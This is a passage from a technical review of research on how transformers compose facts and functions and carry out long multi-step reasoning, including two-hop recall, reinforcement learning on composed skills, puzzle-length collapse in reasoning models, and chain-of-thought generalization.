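If upper layers lack the facts stored in lower layers, sharing weights between them should help. Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, a design related to looped transformers. The network then learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than it did the other facts.

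*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks with shared layers that had already learned to combine isolated facts could do the same with new ones. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts, together with old facts and questions about the old facts. When a question used a new fact first and an old one second, the networks learned to answer almost at once. When the new fact came second, they found the right bridge entity (the one linking the two facts) but not the answer, and they needed much more training or more examples of such questions to succeed.

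In a network with shared layers, the weights that store a new fact are also available for the second lookup, so a missing copy of the fact in the upper layers can't be the whole explanation. The network may also have trouble doing the second lookup with the internal vector for Michelle that it produced as an answer, instead of with the input "Michelle".

### Identity bridges and direct links

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this mismatch by replacing the vector for "Michelle" in "Michelle, born in" with the vector for "Barack's wife". A network trained only on single facts could not use the substituted vector. They then added training examples in which the network had to repeat the bridge entity, producing "Michelle" from the input "Michelle". With this identity bridge, networks trained with one kind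 of first relation answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, even though their training included none.

However, the networks had apparently not learned to do two lookups. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model in which each input token adds a fixed score to every possible answer:

$$f(X)=\Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big)W_{\text{proj}}.$$

Here $E_{x_t}$ is the vector for token $x_t$, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the sum of these vectors into scores. Invented numbers show how this can work:

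| Token | Michelle | Another person | 1964 | Another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Michelle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wife | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

"Barack, wife" gives Michelle the highest total, 5, and "Barack, wife, born in" gives 1964 the highest total, 6. If the row for "Barack" had no point for 1964, both years would get the same total. It has that point because training tends to produce simple score tables with similar rows, and the identity bridge gives the row for "Michelle" a high score for both "Michelle" and "1964". Without the bridge, nothing would link the rows for "Barack" and "Michelle". Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the simplified model answers two-hop questions correctly with the identity bridge and fails without it.

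This solution links Barack directly to 1964, his wife's birth year, which can lead to wrong answers if the data also include his mother, born in 1942. "Barack" then raises the scores of both years, and "wife" adds the same amount to a given year's score whoever the question is about. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of relations per person rose from one to nine, both in the simplified model and in full transformers.

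Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights improved accuracy on these harder datasets. They also brought the vector for "Barack's wife" closer to the one for "Michelle", and accuracy rose as the two became more alike. This suggests that the similarity helps the network do the second lookup, although the researchers judged similarity partly from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

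Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary architecture and changed how the facts appear in training. They added a copy of each fact with a filler token that moved its relation to the second relation's position in a two-hop question. On a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task, the network fully learned to combine isolated facts.

Three further tests narrowed down the cause:

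| Change to the training data | Result for isolated facts |
|---|---|
| Filler format only for the isolated facts | failure |
| Filler format for some of the isolated facts | partial success |
| No two-hop questions | failure |

Facts used in two-hop questions apparently need the same format as isolated facts, so that the network can process both the same way. The identity bridge did not work in this setting, which had more relations and no two-hop questions.

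The result fits the layer-order explanation if the filler format leads training to store a usable copy of each fact in a later layer, but accuracy alone can't show where the facts are stored. A model with separate weights for each layer can still do the task, so part of the failure comes from the training data.

Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. Venuto and Venuto cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues in which moving an internal vector from a later layer to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of failed two-hop answers, as expected if the model finds the bridge entity too late. But Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the answer sometimes became readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity did, which a simple sequence of two lookups can't explain.

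### Two-hop questions in large language models

Success on questions about real people is hard to interpret, because a model may have memorized the answer from a text that mentioned both facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing".

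The training data contained both facts for 693 such chains, with each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also contained the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. On the other 243, the models could recall the single facts and did well with written steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues also tested the layer-order explanation. They trained the facts needed first only in the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the facts needed second only in higher ones, but the model still failed. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so the original models should have got about 50% right if order were the only obstacle. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity didn't help either, because the training did not carry over to new questions.

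Direct answers were more often correct when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when the model had learned the second fact in pretraining. In a test of the last case, Llama 3 8B learned only new facts, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and then had to name that language's creator or year of release. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

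Balesni and colleagues found this contrast surprising and did not explain it. The later experiments with small networks suggest a reason. In those experiments too, a new fact worked as the first step if the network had already learned to use the second fact as a second step. Pretraining text mentions well-known facts in many contexts, so it probably gives a model practice at using them as a second step, which the model doesn't get with facts from fine-tuning.

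Even a correct answer may not involve two lookups when the question is asked. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then gave them questions with the first relation removed, such as one asking for a novel's birthplace instead of its author's. When models had learned to answer the full question, the author's birthplace had also become a more likely answer to the shortened one. Training had apparently linked the novel directly to the city. Balesni and colleagues used invented people in their test, which rules out memorized answers, but fine-tuning could have created such links.

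Wang and colleagues report that the gap between knowing two facts and combining them is no smaller in larger models, while Balesni and colleagues found signs that it may be shrinking. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Reinforcement learning on composed functions

Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models learned from correct intermediate results. In reinforcement learning, a language model instead writes its own attempts at a problem, and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it has learned separately. Their task, which *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) later adopted, used 24 string functions, and they varied the depth, meaning the number of functions in a chain. They concluded that models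 trained this way can learn new skills by combining old ones.

Rewarding a model for single skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills may not carry over to combinations, while training on combinations improved the separate skills.

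Even rewarding models for solving combined problems doesn't always work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning substantially improved their results on chains of three to five problems if their earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help, although the models could solve each part. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

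*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for chains of four string functions. Models trained only with reinforcement learning stayed below 3%. Models that had first trained on worked combinations started at about 40% and reached about 50%. With functions that don't change the length of the string, this second group rose from 48% to 61%.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), by contrast, first trained models only on the separate skills, then used reinforcement learning to train them on combinations. These models did better on the most unfamiliar problems than models first trained on worked examples of combinations, but worse on problems closer to the training data.

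The starting success rate may explain much of this disagreement. As in self-training with checked answers, a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. A model that makes 16 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10% chance of success, finds at least one correct answer 81% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it does so 1.6% of the time. Success also becomes rarer with depth, as errors accumulate. The same method could therefore succeed or fail depending on the starting model and the task.

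Once a model can combine two steps, the ability often extends to longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and tested models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
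| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models trained on single problems already solved many chains of three, so the improvement reflects better use of an existing ability. It is still generalization, because the chains were longer than those in training.

New combinations can differ in structure as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models generalize to more numbers than in training and to expressions with new structures. Models mastered balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones. Expressions that nest to the right, such as 8 − (2 × (3 + 4)), remained difficult even compared with others of the same depth.

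These results show that models can reuse parts in new structures after reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates this ability, because pretraining data already includes many worked solutions with several steps. A stricter test would use combinations that the model never solves before reinforcement learning, even in a very large number of attempts.

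## Problems with many steps in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their accuracy still falls as problems require more steps. Some of this decline occurs because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. A model may also lack a procedure that works for longer problems, which can reduce accuracy in much the same way.

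### The arithmetic of long solutions

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, that is 37% for a hundred steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

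$$H_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 |

An improvement in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is hard to notice in a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

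The formula also gives a rough test for a missing algorithm. A model that solves 90% of ten-step problems should solve about 35% of hundred-step problems if its error rate per step stays the same. If it solves none, the steps have become less reliable.

### Multiplication before reasoning models

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. To rule out lack of practice as the cause, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering sizes such as 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits but not 4 × 3. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the steps of long multiplication.

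An accumulation of small errors can't explain this loss of accuracy. Multiplying a 4-digit number by a 3-digit number takes only about a third more work than multiplying two 3-digit numbers, so a model that was nearly perfect on the smaller problem would have lost little accuracy if its error rate per step had stayed constant. The model also didn't discover a general method late in training, as the small networks trained on two-hop questions did. Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 to continue training without written steps and $40,000 to continue it with them, but neither run improved accuracy on larger products.

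"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) proposes that the models it tested matched parts of each calculation to calculations from training. Some digits of a product are easy to get this way. The last digit of 347 × 528 depends only on 7 × 8, and the first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned both patterns, so they often got some digits right when the whole answer was wrong.

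Dziri and colleagues also argue that producing an answer one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle, but later results contradict this. Small transformers generalized to larger products when they used scratchpads and position labels designed for multiplication. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 results predate reasoning models, so they are poor evidence about what current models can do. For example, GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of the synthetic tasks used to compare theories of transformers.

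### Puzzles with more and more moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

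The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

| Puzzle | Size $n$ | Fewest moves | Typical point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | $2^n-1$ | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | pairs of actor and agent | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
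| Blocks World | blocks | depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks (DeepSeek-R1) |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed completely on the largest. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had most of their token allowance left.

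Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi drops steeply partly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that solved 90% of five-disk puzzles and kept the same error rate per move would solve 42% with eight disks, 18% with nine and 3% with ten.

However, the first errors did not fit a constant error rate per move. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. At a constant rate, the first error should come at about the same move on average in both. The model was also nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed at river crossings that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them. If so, the river-crossing failure has more to do with unfamiliarity than with length.

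In another test, the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps. But if a model already knows the procedure and makes mistakes while carrying it out, giving it the procedure again probably wouldn't help.

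### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments themselves had caused much of the apparent collapse. The clearest error was that the original study counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version. Most models had already collapsed at three pairs, so the impossible puzzles don't explain the result.

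Output limits explain less of the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi than Lawsen first thought. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a complete solution with up to about twelve disks. The revised study excludes larger puzzles. A complete solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens.

Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not illegal ones. In eight-disk puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found the first failed move at around move 40 of 255.

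A further test made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, in case random choices had caused the errors. The model then collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random choices.

In Lawsen's other test, four models had to write a program that prints the 32,767 moves for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves directly. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models could therefore state the general procedure, but they may have memorized the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. A correct program gives a user the moves, but it doesn't show that the network can carry out the procedure itself.

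### Long execution and a model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Each word counted as one step.

Most of the ordinary models tested were almost perfect on the first step. But with one word per turn and no written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of attempts would still have been free of mistakes at that point, so the error rate must have risen during the task.

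To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When all of them were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so text length alone was not a problem for them. But wrong answers made these models less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and that after many wrong totals, another wrong total becomes more likely.

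Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Their chains of thought also didn't refer back to earlier answers. In ordinary models, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem, but asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

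Another test gave all the words at once and looked for the largest number that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Ordinary models that answered directly could not manage more than six. These are the results for four reasoning models, with the constant step accuracy that would produce them:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
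| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step is therefore enough to explain why GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model can work out a sum by adding up several groups of numbers separately, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 updates that each depend on the one before.

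### When written steps fail on new combinations

In these addition tasks, the steps were familiar and only their number grew. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested new combinations of steps instead. They argue that chain of thought imitates the reasoning in the training data and breaks down outside it.

They trained models from scratch on short strings of letters with two functions. "Replace" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. "Move" puts the first letter at the end, giving PPLEA. The models wrote the intermediate string before the final answer:

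| Training sequences | Test sequence | Intermediate steps right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

The training data may explain this pattern. In the first row, every training sequence that began with "move" continued with "replace", so a model could ignore the second instruction. Given "move, move" and APPLE, such a model would write the correct first string, PPLEA, but then write CCYRN instead of PLEAP. The second row has the same problem with the functions swapped. In the last two rows, the model could apply the functions in the only order it had learned. The intermediate string would then be wrong, but the answer would be right because both orders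 give the same result.

The models imitated their training sequences, as Zhao and colleagues claim, but training on two functions and so few combinations required little else. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models, which trained on more functions and combinations, handled new ones almost perfectly. In Zhao and colleagues' own follow-up, making the unseen kind of data just 0.015% of the training data was usually enough for a model to generalize quickly.

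Their theory doesn't predict failure either. It bounds the error on new problems by the training error plus $2B\Delta$ and a small sampling term, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. For sequences that never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1, so the bound exceeds $2B$. Since the loss can never exceed $B$, the bound rules out neither failure nor perfect answers.

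### When written steps extend to longer problems

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compare single steps with the training data instead of whole problems. A twenty-step problem may be new even if each of its steps is familiar. A wrong final answer requires a first wrong step, and up to that point the model works from correct intermediate results. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step. For a problem with $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, Liang and colleagues prove that

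$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss at step $i$ on correct intermediate results. The factor in front doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the sum usually does. Reusing a reliable step can thus extend a model's range, though not without limit.

They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to apply a chain of operations to strings of six symbols. The operations were reversing the string, swapping symbols in pairs, doubling each symbol, removing consecutive duplicates and moving the first symbol to the end. The training sets in this table all contained about 5,000 single steps:

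| Training chains | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written steps clearly helped the model generalize to longer chains, but accumulated errors explain only part of the remaining decline. The model solved 99.3% of three-step problems, so at the same error rate per step it should have solved about 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79.3%. Longer chains begin with a longer list of operations than any in training, and they can contain more doublings, which produce longer strings. Some of the later steps may therefore have been unfamiliar to the model.

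The model also handled new combinations. In another set of experiments, one operation appeared in training only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, while the others also appeared in chains of three and five. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

This success depended partly on the model repeating the current string and the list of remaining operations at every step, which kept everything it needed for the next step in one place. When Liang and colleagues removed this explicit state, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 91.6% to 89.3% on five-step ones. On seven-step problems, which were longer than any in training, it fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Without the full state, the model has to work out from earlier text where it is in the chain, which was also the difficulty with plain scratchpads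 for parity.

Models in these experiments thus needed enough practice with single steps in varied contexts, and an explicit record of the state, to extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues' training sequences probably didn't provide the right practice, since a correct intermediate string didn't help a model whose training hadn't required it to read the next instruction. The two studies are also harder to compare because Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model.

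A model can reuse a step without writing it down. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small looped transformers to decide whether two points in a network are connected. With more loops, they could follow longer paths than those in training. Training them to give the right answer after every loop made them worse at this in the wider networks, perhaps because they had to guess before the information had travelled far enough. Liang and colleagues did not have this problem because they trained their model to produce the correct next state rather than an early final answer.

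Dividing a problem into more steps doesn't always help. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each step as a choice among $m$ options. They argue that the error of such a choice grows in proportion to $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Take $d=4$ and a problem with 10,000 possible answers:

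| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 8 | about 3.2 | 14.2 |

Beyond about five steps, the extra chances of error outweigh the benefit of easier choices. The calculation assumes that every level of choices has the same amount of training data and that the model can't correct a wrong choice. It offers one possible reason why reasoning models had no advantage on the easiest puzzles.

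### Task horizons and training lengths

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. Sinha and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that this length had been doubling about every seven months for software tasks. Under their formula, each doubling requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, for example from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%.

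Longer time horizons are real progress, but they don't by themselves show length generalization, because the models may have trained on tasks just as long. Companies don't publish the lengths of their training tasks, but these have probably grown too, because reinforcement learning lets developers train models on long tasks without paying people to demonstrate every step. Human working time is also an imprecise measure of length, since a long task may consist of many familiar steps or a few unfamiliar ones.

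A long horizon on software tasks also does not guarantee reliable execution on other tasks. In 2026, for example, some leading models often miscopied repetitive strings, at least when they used little or no reasoning.

A direct test would limit the length of the tasks used in reinforcement learning and then measure accuracy at each step of longer tasks. If step accuracy stayed constant past the limit, the model would have extrapolated, even if accumulated errors still lowered its success rate on whole tasks. If step accuracy dropped at the limit, handling longer tasks would depend on training on longer tasks. Developers could run this test on their own models, since they know which tasks they trained on.
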